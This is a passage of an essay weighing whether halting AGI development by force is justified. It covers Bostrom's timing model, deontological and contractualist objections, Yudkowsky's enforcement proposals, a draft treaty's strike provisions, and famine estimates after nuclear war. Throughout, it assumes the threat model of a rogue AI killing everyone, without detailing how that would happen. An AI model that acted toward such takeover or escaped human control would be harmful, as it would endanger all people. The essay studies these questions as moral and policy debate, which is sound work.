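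The timing model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The average person does have about 40 years left, but most of the deaths come towards the end of that time. With the lower rate, and research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, launching is better than waiting only if the risk is below roughly 7%, rather than 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to about ten years. This correction doesn't affect the comparison between launching now and never launching, but it considerably weakens the case against a halt of a few years.

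The choice between counting lives and counting years matters just as much. Suppose a successful launch would immediately end all other deaths. A thirty-year halt would then allow about 1.9 billion deaths. The expected deaths from an immediate launch would be eight billion multiplied by the risk of failure, so launching would lead to fewer deaths over those thirty years only if the risk were below about 23%. The 97% limit comes from counting years, because each survivor would gain so many years that a small chance of survival outweighs a large chance of death.

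In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. A reader concluded that his first model would also favour killing 97% of people for certain if the remaining 3% could live for the 1,400 years he assumes, since that averages 42 years a person instead of 40. The reader thought almost everyone would find that deal reprehensible, and pointed out that it is better than Bostrom's gamble in one respect, because some people would survive to have descendants. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even when the numbers match, and that a lottery would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others, which egalitarians would dislike. Both answers are reasonable, but they rely on considerations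 that a sum of life-years leaves out.

### The old, the young and ordinary medicine

Older and younger people have conflicting interests, which an average of 40 years obscures. Suppose that an 80-year-old has eight years left and a ten-year-old has seventy, and that a successful launch would add twenty years to each life. Launching at once raises the 80-year-old's life expectancy if the risk is below 71%, but raises the child's only if the risk is below 22%. If success would give both of them 1,400 years, each would prefer an immediate launch to none, but they would still disagree about the date. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, then under Bostrom's formula the 80-year-old would choose to launch immediately and the child would choose to wait about fourteen years, by which time the 80-year-old would probably be dead.

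Bostrom rejects the view that the child should take priority because the 80-year-old has already had a full life, though he grants that this view would lead to much longer delays. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are often ill and lonely, which superintelligence might change. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He also points out that the generations care about each other. Grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

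A halt would also cause fewer deaths if medicine kept improving without superintelligence. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait fifty years for safer AI with less risk of dying than they would now face in ten. Several readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the progress of safety research in great detail. He replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He takes this as another reason to pause as late as possible. It is equally a reason to exempt medical AI from a halt, as Yudkowsky briefly considered doing.

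### People left out of the sum

Many of Bostrom's critics objected most to the exclusion of future people. One said the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble humanity's existence on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied in the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he would not argue that excluding future people is correct, but sees it as one component of a more complex view, worth examining separately. It is a serious position in philosophy, and *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* lists a growing number of philosophers who accept a conclusion about future people that once seemed to refute it.

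A small concern for future people changes the results a great deal. Another reader rebuilt the timing model and assumed people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grew from eight months to eleven years. Those alive today could still expect about 1,000 more years on average, and the risk of extinction would fall from about 19% to 6%, a trade most parents would probably welcome.

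Jones's model includes future generations, and in one version this strengthens the case for using AI. When he discounts the future very little and assumes AI halves the death rate, the tolerable risk exceeds 90%, because people in every later generation also live longer. Without the fall in mortality, discounting the future so little lowers the tolerable risk to about 3% or less for the more curved utility functions. But Jones compares using AI with never using it. If people can wait and use a safer version, waiting is better for future generations, because they still receive nearly all the benefit.

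The comparison with surgery also fails on consent. A heart patient decides about his own operation, but nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they accept the risk of AGI. Decker believes they would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, though he gives no evidence that they would accept a large one. Bostrom himself says that few people would take a coin flip that might double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. He says his analysis can inform whoever makes the decision, and he doubts that the process will be fully legitimate. A halt has the same problem, because nobody would ask the patients who die waiting.

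These patients are still in a different position from the workers in a bombed datacenter. A government that bans large training runs not only fails to help them but stops others from helping, much like someone who holds a surgeon back from the operating table. But it doesn't give them the disease, and nobody has the cure at the time of the ban. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will therefore resist Andreessen's word "murder", even while agreeing that the deaths count against the halt.

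## The view that rights limit which deaths may be traded

Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die does not count all deaths equally. Many philosophers go further and believe that people have rights against certain kinds of treatment, and that these rights can apply even when violating them would save more lives. Philosophers call such views deontological.

### Killing people and using them

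A surgeon has five patients who will die unless they get new organs, and a healthy patient whose organs would save all five. Almost nobody thinks he may kill the healthy patient. The simplest explanation is that he would be killing one person, whereas by doing nothing he would only let five die. If he had a drug that could save either one dying patient or two others, he could give it to the two without killing anyone.

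Another case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* shows that this can't be the whole explanation. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can switch it to a siding where it will kill one. Most people think she may, even though her action causes the man's death. Some philosophers say this is because she only redirects an existing danger. Others say it is because she doesn't use the man. She would still save the five if the siding were empty, whereas the surgeon needs the healthy patient's body. This also explains why most people would refuse to push a heavy man into the trolley's path to stop it.

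The two explanations disagree about the airstrike on a datacenter. The strike would not use the cleaners inside as a means, since the bombs would destroy the chips just as well if the building were empty. A view that forbids only using people as a means would therefore allow the strike if it did enough good. Philosophers who rely on redirection usually think the bystander may turn the trolley towards the man on the siding but may not set a second trolley rolling towards him. The allied states would be doing something closer to setting off a second trolley, because their bombs would be a new danger.

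The sanctions that Yudkowsky thought a treaty might require may be harder to justify than bombs. If the plan is for hungry families to put pressure on their government, it uses their hunger as a means, much as the surgeon would use his patient. An official could reply that he foresaw the hunger but intended only to cut off the government's money. Critics of deontology dislike distinctions that people can escape so easily by redescribing their intentions. Some also think that letting a person die when one could easily save them is as bad as killing them. If they are right, the patients who die waiting for a cure count in full against a halt.

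Defenders of the strike could also argue that if a company is about to kill eight billion people, killing two hundred would prevent far more rights violations than it commits. Deontologists usually answer that the rule forbids each of us to kill, even to reduce the total number of killings. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this as one of the most serious difficulties for deontology, because it is odd to care so much about a wrong and yet refuse to reduce how often it happens.

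### Whether the numbers count

A more radical objection is that harms to different people can't be added together. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagined that we could save either one stranger, David, or five others. He thought the larger number gave us no reason to save the five. He would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* points out that his reasoning would apply even if the choice were between David and five million people.

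Taurek thought that each of the five stands to lose as much as David does, and that nobody stands to lose five times as much. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replied that we understand sums of suffering within one life. A person might decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse than a single migraine. If fifty people have one headache each, there is about as much suffering as if one person had all fifty, although no one person feels all of it.

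Taurek also argued that David would be permitted to save himself rather than the five, and that whatever is permissible for David must be permissible for us. Parfit answered that the permission belongs to David alone. People may be allowed to save their own arm rather than a stranger's life, but if they could save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, without losing anything themselves, they should save the life. He also did not think that saving the five shows less concern for David. We save the larger number because we give each person's survival equal weight, or as he puts it, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Frances Kamm also defended adding across people, by imagining headaches that trade off, so that when one person's begins another's stops. According to notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), she was working towards the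 claim that we can judge outcomes from an impersonal point of view as well as from each person's own.

Most philosophers side with Parfit and Kamm. But Parfit conceded that we might have a duty to prevent one much greater harm rather than any number of much smaller ones, even if the smaller harms together made the worse outcome. Someone can therefore agree that numbers affect which outcome is worse without agreeing that they always decide what to do.

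In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, William D'Alessandro warns that views like Taurek's would be reckless about extinction. Some of Taurek's sympathisers prefer a weighted coin, which favours the larger group in proportion to its size. In a choice between extinction and losing half the population, that coin would still leave a one in three chance of extinction. The warning seems too harsh, because if the people who die in the smaller disaster would also have died in the larger one, they lose nothing by it and the other half are saved. There is then no conflict for a coin to settle. Taurek's followers could accept a halt that killed billions if they were certain that everyone would otherwise die at about the same time. They would face a conflict only if some of those billions would otherwise have lived.

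### When the rule gives way

Few deontologists today would follow Kant in endorsing the saying "do justice though the world perish". In a 1989 article on torture, the legal philosopher Michael Moore defended threshold deontology, now the usual alternative. On his view, we may not kill or torture one innocent person to save two or three others, but doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if it would save enough people.

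Larry Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, questioned whether anyone can say where the threshold lies. If it takes a thousand lives to justify torturing an innocent person, why not nine hundred or two thousand? He also argued that a threshold has odd implications for cases just below it. If the threshold is a thousand and 999 people are in danger, a rescuer could put one more person in danger and would then be allowed to kill an innocent bystander to save them all.

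The demand for an exact number isn't very troubling. Nobody can say on which day a child becomes an adult, but a forty-year-old is certainly one. Alexander's deeper complaint, as Moore himself sums it up in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), is that deontologists add thresholds only to escape counterexamples and nothing else in their theory supports them. In some versions the threshold is higher for worse acts, and critics suspect these versions are a kind of consequentialism that gives extra weight to harm the agent personally causes. Whatever the right theory is, though, the alternative to a threshold is to let everyone die rather than kill one innocent person, and very few people could accept that.

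Extinction would cross the threshold if any disaster would. A strike that killed two hundred people and was certain to save everybody else would save about forty million people for each person killed. But threshold deontology gives much less support to the rest of what Yudkowsky's reply allowed. A halt that killed four billion people to save the other four billion would save only one person for each person killed, fewer than the five the surgeon saves. If saving a thousand lives were enough to justify one killing, the halt would be justified in killing up to about eight million people.

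A fixed ratio looks too rigid at this scale. The same rule would forbid killing ten million people to save the other 7.99 billion, since that saves only 799 people for each one killed. Some deontologists might say instead that once the threshold is passed, we should choose whichever outcome is best. They would then accept any death toll that left enough survivors, as Yudkowsky did. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that defenders of thresholds haven't settled how to reason beyond them, and their answer here could make a difference of billions of lives.

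It is also unclear how a threshold applies when extinction is only probable. If we multiply the lives at stake by the probability of losing them, a strike that removes a 1% risk of extinction saves 80 million lives in expectation, or 400,000 for each of the two hundred people it kills, which passes the threshold of a thousand. A strike that removes a risk of one in 100,000 saves only 400 for each person killed and fails. But if an expected number is enough, an exception meant for rare catastrophes would apply to any technology that someone could plausibly connect with a small risk of extinction. Many people would want strong evidence that the disaster was coming before they let anyone kill to prevent it. D'Alessandro points out that any cut-off for probability will be as arbitrary as a cut-off for numbers. A deontologist probably needs one anyway, because a rule against any chance of causing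 serious harm would forbid almost everything.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, the philosophers best known for arguing that the far future should guide our choices, don't rely on thresholds of this kind. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) argues that when the stakes are very high, one ought to choose a near-best option, provided that doing so violates no serious side constraint and requires comparatively little personal sacrifice. They believe today's most important decisions meet these conditions, and they give spending a billion dollars on AI safety as one example. They explicitly allow that some acts, possibly including torture, may be wrong however much is at stake. Their argument might justify a rich government's funding of safety research, but it doesn't support an airstrike that kills cleaners.

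*In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* calls this principle extremely modest, because moderate deontologists already let serious constraints give way when enough is at stake. Andreas Mogensen, in *Staking our future*, rejects a stronger version, on which high stakes tend to make constraints insignificant by comparison. Justifying killing by the size of the future requires either a principle at least that strong or a threshold and an explanation of why this case crosses it.

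### People who would die anyway

Defenders of a deadly halt can also reply to those who appeal to rights that, if AGI is certain to arrive and kill everyone, the people who die in a war over the halt would soon have died anyway.

Bernard Williams described the best-known example of such a choice in 1973. Jim, a traveller, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one captive himself. If he accepts, the others will go free, and if he refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. The captives beg him to accept. Williams thought Jim probably should accept, but objected to utilitarians who find the answer obvious, as if it made no difference to Jim that he would be the one to kill.

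Jim is easier to excuse because the man he shoots loses only a few minutes of life and all the captives have asked him to do it. If he picks at random, he also raises each captive's chance of survival from zero to 95%. Many deontologists distinguish causing a death from hastening one that is about to happen. On this view, if a falling climber is dragging his rescuer over a cliff, the rescuer may cut the rope. Other deontologists would not let Jim shoot, because he would be using one captive's death as a means to free the rest. That objection has less force against a war, since most of its victims die as a side effect.

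A war to prevent AGI resembles Jim's choice more closely the sooner and more surely AI would have killed the war's victims anyway. Suppose that AGI will certainly arrive in five years and kill everyone, and that a war begun now would certainly prevent it but kill half of humanity at random. Suppose also that, as in Bostrom's model, people spared by both would live another 40 years on average. The war would then raise average remaining life from five years to 20, since half of people would get none and half would get 40. Nobody knows who will die, so each person has a selfish reason to want the war. But each victim loses five years, far more than Jim's captive does. A murderer can't excuse himself by saying that his victim had only five years to live, so the case for the war has to rest mainly on the improvement in everyone's prospects.

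Now suppose that the risk from AI is only 10%, and that an AGI which doesn't kill everyone leaves lifespans as they are. The war would replace each person's 10% chance of dying because of AI with a 50% chance of dying in the war. It would cut their remaining life expectancy from 36.5 years (a 90% chance of 40 and a 10% chance of five) to 20. There is a 90% chance that the people killed in the war would not have been killed by AI. Unlike Jim's captives, people could not reasonably beg for this, because it would worsen everyone's prospects.

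The argument fails well before the risk falls to 10%, because in this example the war raises life expectancy only if the risk is above about 57%. Doubt about whether AGI will arrive, or whether it would kill everyone, can bring the risk below that. If one is certain and the other has an even chance, the risk is 50%. Someone who thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving, and a 60% chance of killing everyone if it does, puts the risk at 54%, and on these figures the war would give everyone worse prospects.

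Even complete certainty would not make the war good for everyone, because some people are much more likely than others to die in a nuclear war. Someone who lives near a missile base and has a 90% chance of dying in the war can expect to live four more years if it happens and five if it doesn't. Likewise, if the captain had already chosen which captive Jim must shoot, that man would have had no reason to join the others in begging Jim to do it.

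### Whose risk, and whose complaint

All these calculations judge a risk by each person's prospects. We could also judge it by the complaints of the people it eventually harms. Emma Curran shows the difference in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. A disease will kill exactly one of a million people, and nobody can tell which. A pill would save that person but make all million nauseous. Suppose that, for each of them, the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million chance of death. The pill then makes everyone's prospects slightly worse. But without it, one person will die and could complain of that, while with it nobody could complain of anything worse than nausea.

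A war that kills half of humanity to remove a 10% risk from AI is wrong from both standpoints. It makes everyone's prospects worse and gives four billion people a complaint of certain death. The people whom AI might have killed have complaints against not fighting, but Curran would discount each of these by nine-tenths, because the war lowers each person's risk by only ten percentage points.

Both standpoints also make much smaller acts of enforcement hard to justify. Curran discusses contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare complaints one pair at a time, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. In another of Curran's examples, we can either remove a 0.005% risk of death from 100 million people or almost certainly cure one dying man, Arthur. If the risks are independent, we can expect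 to save about 5,000 people, and a contractualist who looks at the eventual victims might favour them over Arthur. But if the disease will kill either all 100 million or nobody, no possible outcome contains 5,000 deaths. Each person has only a very weak complaint, so on either standpoint a contractualist would save Arthur.

Curran puts rogue AI in the all-or-nothing category, along with asteroids. Suppose bombing one datacenter among many would lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. This would save eight million lives in expectation, but each of the eight billion beneficiaries would be only one in a thousand more likely to survive, while each worker in the building would die. By Curran's reasoning, the workers have the stronger claim. Their case is also stronger than Arthur's, because Curran writes about whom to help, and the workers would be killed.

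Curran knows that this reasoning can lead to unwelcome conclusions. It seems to imply that a government should cure one dying man rather than protect a city of ten million from a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. She replies that a government with a long programme of disaster prevention can expect to save somebody eventually, since some disaster will happen. This reply works much less well for extinction, which can happen only once. A strict contractualist might even have to accept that one worker's certain death outweighs a 50% chance of death for everybody on Earth, which is very hard to believe. It seems better to allow harms of similar seriousness to be added up, so that billions of 50% chances of death can outweigh one certain death. Curran argues that longtermist projects would do badly even on such a view, because they typically make only tiny changes to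 risk.

*Longtermism and aggregation* raises the same conflict as an objection to longtermism more generally, and Heikkinen also finds that limits on adding up benefits undermine longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill reply that these limits would excuse too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, could improve any particular person's prospects only slightly, yet at least some people in such positions clearly have a duty to act. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks tiny benefits never matter. But the examples concern what people must contribute themselves, so they leave open whether a state may kill bystanders for tiny benefits.

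Contractualists also have much less basis than Parfit for counting the loss of people who would never be born. Curran gives future people the same standing to complain as anyone alive, but keeps the size of the future population fixed to avoid questions about the value of creating people. An AI that caused extinction would prevent those people from existing, and D'Alessandro observes that on Scanlon's view people who never exist presumably have no rights or interests. A contractualist could therefore accept that 500 trillion future lives were at stake and still hold that none of those people would have a complaint that could justify killing a cleaner.

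Imposed risk is also a problem for the developers of AGI. Most views based on rights or agreement forbid imposing serious harm on people without their consent, and most of the world hasn't consented to AGI. Decker, who compared such risks with those of driving, adds that anyone who argues about their size has become a consequentialist. This is a mistake, because a deontologist can forbid exposing people to more than some small chance of death without their consent, whatever the benefits.

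A better defence of the developers is that AGI might improve everyone's prospects, as Bostrom's model suggests it could. Curran's method of comparing complaints seems to support this defence, since a dying patient whom AGI would certainly cure has more to lose from a halt than a healthy person has from a 10% risk of extinction. But most deontologists think the healthy person's request not to be endangered is much harder to refuse than the patient's request to be rescued. Improving people's prospects also doesn't usually remove the need for their consent. A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient for his own good, but not on a conscious one who refuses, and most of the people whom AGI would endanger are able to give or refuse consent.

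Like AGI developers, states that bombed a datacenter would endanger people without their consent, including people in neutral countries who might die in a resulting war. If lack of consent makes it wrong to build AGI at a 10% risk of killing everyone, it also makes it wrong to launch a strike with a 10% risk of starting a war that kills billions, unless the danger from AGI gives the states a justification that the developers lack.

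## The view that only states may use force, and only within limits

States routinely take people's money and lock them up, and sometimes kill them, all of which would be crimes if anyone else did them. Many people who would never let an individual attack an AI company would let governments shut it down by law, and some would let an alliance of states bomb a datacenter that defied the law. They care who uses force and under what rules, as well as how many lives it might save. Yudkowsky proposed state enforcement of roughly this kind in the TIME article, and in 2026 he explained why he thinks the law makes a moral difference.

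### Force that people can avoid

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky starts with taxes. Someone who refuses to pay, then refuses to pay the fine, and then tries to escape from jail may be shot, so tax law ultimately rests on violence. But in a well-run state, everyone knows they can avoid being shot by paying their taxes. This kind of force is predictable and avoidable, and it comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn. Yudkowsky thinks this distinguishes it from banditry, though he doesn't claim that it is always just, since a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of his harvest can avoid violence and still be treated terribly.

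A law against superintelligence would also have to apply everywhere. A city can make its own rules about cigarette smoke because the smoke harms only people nearby. But a datacenter in Iceland could produce an AI that kills people on the other side of the planet, so a ban in one country would protect nobody. Yudkowsky thinks that if someone shut down 5% of AI research, everyone would still die, only slightly later, which is partly why he rejects attacks by individuals.

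His example of enforcement is North Korea, which he says may have around fifty nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored datacenter, he would have diplomats say that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, but would accept the risk. As in 2023, he wants the allies to state the threat plainly beforehand.

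The comparison with taxes is weaker than it looks because tax law threatens only the person who doesn't pay. An airstrike would be predictable and avoidable for the government in Pyongyang, which could close the datacenter, but for hardly anyone else. The cleaners inside couldn't close it, and neither could the people of Seoul, whom North Korea might attack in retaliation.

A commenter on the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states reliably provide it. States make exceptions to their own rules, as when prosecutors choose whom to charge. The commenter also pointed out that when the English Parliament fought Charles I, it claimed legitimacy because it was loyal to norms the king was breaking, not because it was part of the state. Yudkowsky had already limited his claim to well-functioning states, but nothing like one governs relations between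 countries. An alliance that bombed weak countries and negotiated with strong ones would be using the arbitrary force he objects to.

### The terms of a draft treaty

Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute have drafted a treaty of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations (individual calculations by chips) and monitor those of more than 10^22. Nobody could keep more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

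A member suspected of cheating would have five days to explain itself. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, could demand an inspection at 24 hours' notice, make a member give up chips, or call for sanctions. If these measures aren't enough, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware.

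Any member could take such action on credible evidence that someone was trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty's rules, even if that person's state had not joined. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, members would first try measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for overthrowing a government. They would have to publish their reasons and the conditions under which they would stop, and the council would review each action afterwards. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters first, and members could still attack it if it later pursued superintelligence.

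These limits are much stricter than anything in the TIME article, but they have gaps. Yudkowsky wanted force to come from a short list of known sources, but the draft treaty would let every member use it and aims to include nearly every country. If the United States or China bombed a datacenter, it would sit on the council that reviewed the bombing. A country outside the treaty could not use its dispute procedure and would have made no promise not to retaliate.

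Treaties also don't normally bind countries that haven't signed them, a rule stated in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Scher and colleagues appeal instead to self-defence. They argue that the target would be endangering everyone, even if it had broken no promise, and that states may defend themselves against danger whether or not the country posing it has signed a treaty. Their precedents are less helpful, because none involved enforcing an arms treaty against a country that had never joined it. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Iran and Iraq had both joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Security Council had ordered Iraq to accept inspections. A precedent also doesn't show that an action was lawful, and Scher and colleagues themselves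 say it shows only that states can do something, not that it will work.

### Self-defence against an unfinished project

Just-war theory is a long tradition of thought about when and how states may fight. Its criteria are whether the war has a just cause, the danger is imminent, force is the last resort, force is proportionate and likely to succeed, and a legitimate authority has ordered it. The standard just cause is defence against attack.

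Self-defence doesn't always require a hostile intention on the other side. If a country were building a dam that would certainly burst and drown a city across the border, the city's government would have a strong claim to stop it, by force if necessary. A country that builds a datacenter isn't attacking anyone either, even if the AI it produces would kill everyone, and its leaders may sincerely expect the system to cure diseases. But if the extinction assumption is true, the states threatening to strike have a better cause than most states that have gone to war.

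Imminence would be a much bigger problem. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this literally, while others also allow a state to strike first when an attack is about to begin. Hardly any accept force against a danger that may be years away. The draft treaty cites Article 51 in support of "pre-emptive" action, but that term means force used against an attack that is about to happen. Bombing a half-built datacenter would be preventive, because the country would still have to finish the building, install the chips, train a system and fail to control it before anyone abroad was in danger.

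The philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), allows somewhat more than the strict legal reading. He thinks a state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to do harm, is preparing to do it, and will become much more dangerous if the state waits. The datacenter might meet the second and third conditions, but the first assumes an enemy who wants to hurt someone. A defender of the strike could replace intent with a high probability of disaster. This seems reasonable, because intent matters largely as evidence that an attack will come.

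In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban similarly treats imminence as more a matter of probability than of time. He still rejects a general right to preventive war, because two rivals could each see a future threat in the other, and both would then be entitled to attack. He makes an exception only for threats from rogue states, whose militarism, violent record and growing arsenal make an attack very likely. A peaceful country with a large datacenter doesn't fit this description, however dangerous its AI project is.

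The best reply is that a rule allowing force only against imminent danger might forbid a strike until it was too late to help. A state can usually see an army gathering and wait for it to move, but an AI that had escaped its makers' control might give no warning, and by then bombing the datacenter would be useless.

The reply is sound if people know roughly where the danger begins, but at present they don't. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, so they set their limit low. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that many people already use, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow. A low limit is a sensible precaution in a law, and better training methods may make smaller runs more dangerous in future. But a government could break the limit without coming close to building superintelligence, and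 outsiders might find it very hard to tell whether it was trying to build one.

### The people in and around the building

Even if the country's leaders have no right to build the datacenter, most of the people a strike would kill are not leaders. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006), Jeff McMahan argues that people become liable to defensive force, meaning that they lose their right not to be harmed to avert a threat, only if they are morally responsible for that threat. A preventive war comes before the wrong it is supposed to prevent, so ordinary soldiers on the other side may have done nothing yet and may not even know of their government's plans. McMahan thinks this makes preventive war much harder to justify than ordinary defence, but doesn't always rule it out. Some soldiers may already share responsibility, for example because they volunteered to serve a regime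 that they should have known was aggressive.

The engineers are the most likely to be liable, because they are building the system that would cause the harm. An engineer who privately thinks the system has a one in ten chance of killing everyone and keeps working on it has a weak complaint if others use force to stop the work. One who has studied the question and honestly concluded that the system is safe has a stronger complaint. In an earlier paper, McMahan argued that if a careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian, the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defence, because the driver chose an activity that he knew carried a small risk to others. By that standard even the honest engineer might be liable, though many philosophers think the standard is too harsh. Even if engineers are liable, that wouldn't justify hunting them down. Yudkowsky argues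 that other researchers would soon replace anyone who stopped work, and if he is right, killing an engineer would not avert the threat.

Traditional just-war theory treats soldiers guarding the site as legitimate targets because they are armed and part of the fighting. McMahan disagrees. He thinks soldiers who defend their country against an unjustified attack do not make themselves liable to attack, so the guards' liability depends on whether the strike is justified and on what they know, or ought to know, about the building. A conscript who believes he is guarding a bank's computers bears very little responsibility for human extinction.

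Cleaners and nearby residents are not liable on any plausible account. Walzer allows attacks on workers in a tank factory while they are at work, but not on people who supply what soldiers would need even in peacetime, such as food. He might consider a datacenter cleaner closer to the second group. Attackers could then justify the deaths of cleaners and residents only as a side effect they had tried hard to reduce, or as a lesser evil. The draft treaty asks members to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". That is a weak promise, although the draft also requires force to be proportionate.

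Walzer allows a state to attack civilians deliberately only in what he calls a supreme emergency, when the danger is both catastrophic and near. He thinks Britain faced one early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory looked close. Extinction would be catastrophic, but an unfinished datacenter doesn't bring it near enough to meet this standard.

### Last resort and the prospect of success

A large datacenter takes a long time to build, which usually gives other countries time to try something other than force. They can stop selling chips to the country building it, impose sanctions, offer that country a share in safer AI, or demand an inspection. They could also announce the hour of an attack so that everyone can leave. A warning might give the owners time to remove some chips, but killing two hundred people hardly seems a last resort if a day's notice would have saved them. The case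 for acting quickly is stronger once the chips are in place, because a government that expelled the inspectors might finish training before sanctions had any effect.

Anyone who orders a strike also needs a reasonable idea of what it would achieve. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, discusses whether AI could help governments decide when to fight, but much of his argument is about how badly leaders decide now. They regularly overestimate their chances of victory and underestimate the losses, even in wars of self-defence. They also choose the wrong measure of success. American officials in Vietnam counted enemy dead, and the states that attacked Gaddafi's forces in Libya in 2011 were certain to win but gave too little thought to what would follow.

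Missiles would almost certainly destroy an ordinary datacenter above ground. But the treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence for as long as safety research needs, perhaps for decades. Destroying one building would leave the engineers' knowledge intact and give their government a grievance. The government might rebuild in secret or underground, but that would be slow and expensive, so the strike could still delay superintelligence by several years. Whether that counts as success depends on how well safety researchers would use the time and how many more strikes would follow.

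### Proportionality and famine after nuclear war

If nobody retaliated, proportionality would be easy to satisfy, because two hundred deaths are few beside any serious chance of human extinction. Nearly all of the expected harm comes from the possibility of a nuclear war, in which most of the deaths might come from hunger. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight, cool the surface and ruin harvests around the world.

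Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated the resulting deaths in *Nature Food*. They combined climate, crop and fishery models for five possible wars between India and Pakistan and one in which the United States and its allies fight Russia. The last column of the table shows how many people would be without food by the end of the second year if international food trade stopped and everyone else ate just enough to survive.

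| War | Weapons used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
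| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

A 1% chance of the largest war is about 57 million expected deaths, so the two hundred people in the datacenter barely change the total. The risk also depends heavily on which country the allies bomb. North Korea has about fifty weapons, fewer than are used in any of these wars, though some may be much more powerful than 15 kilotons. A strike on Russia or China could lead to a war much closer to the one in the last row.

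These estimates are uncertain, especially about the soot. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war with a hundred 15-kiloton weapons and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a severe global winter. Xia and colleagues also had to guess how people would respond, since governments might ration food well and find new sources, or they might fight over what was left.

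Even the worst of these wars probably wouldn't end the species. In the models, Australia could still feed its population after the largest war, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries, though both would probably receive many hungry refugees. Nobody has tested such a prediction, and the models leave out much that might follow, such as epidemics and further wars. Still, the survivors would very probably outnumber the smallest viable population many thousands of times over. A war that killed most people alive would then meet Yudkowsky's condition. Proportionality is a stricter test, because it requires the strike to prevent more harm than it risks, counting only the part of the danger that the strike removes. If a dozen other countries could build the same system, that part might be small.

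### Who may give the order

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can authorise force against any threat to peace, including one that is not imminent. Its decisions bind every UN member, so it could overcome the objection about countries that haven't signed the treaty. But any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and they include the countries most likely to build superintelligence. A treaty led by the United States and China would already have the support of two of the five.

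Under the draft treaty, members should usually appeal to the Security Council before using force, but they could go ahead if it refused. Yudkowsky could defend this by saying that humanity shouldn't die because France or Russia cast a veto, and if the danger were certain, most people would agree with him. But when the danger is in dispute, having to persuade other countries also tests the evidence, and a state that has failed to persuade them has some reason to doubt its own judgement. An alliance of nearly every country would have much more authority than one government acting alone, though agreement among many countries doesn't by itself give them a right to kill people in another.

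### Deterrence without a treaty

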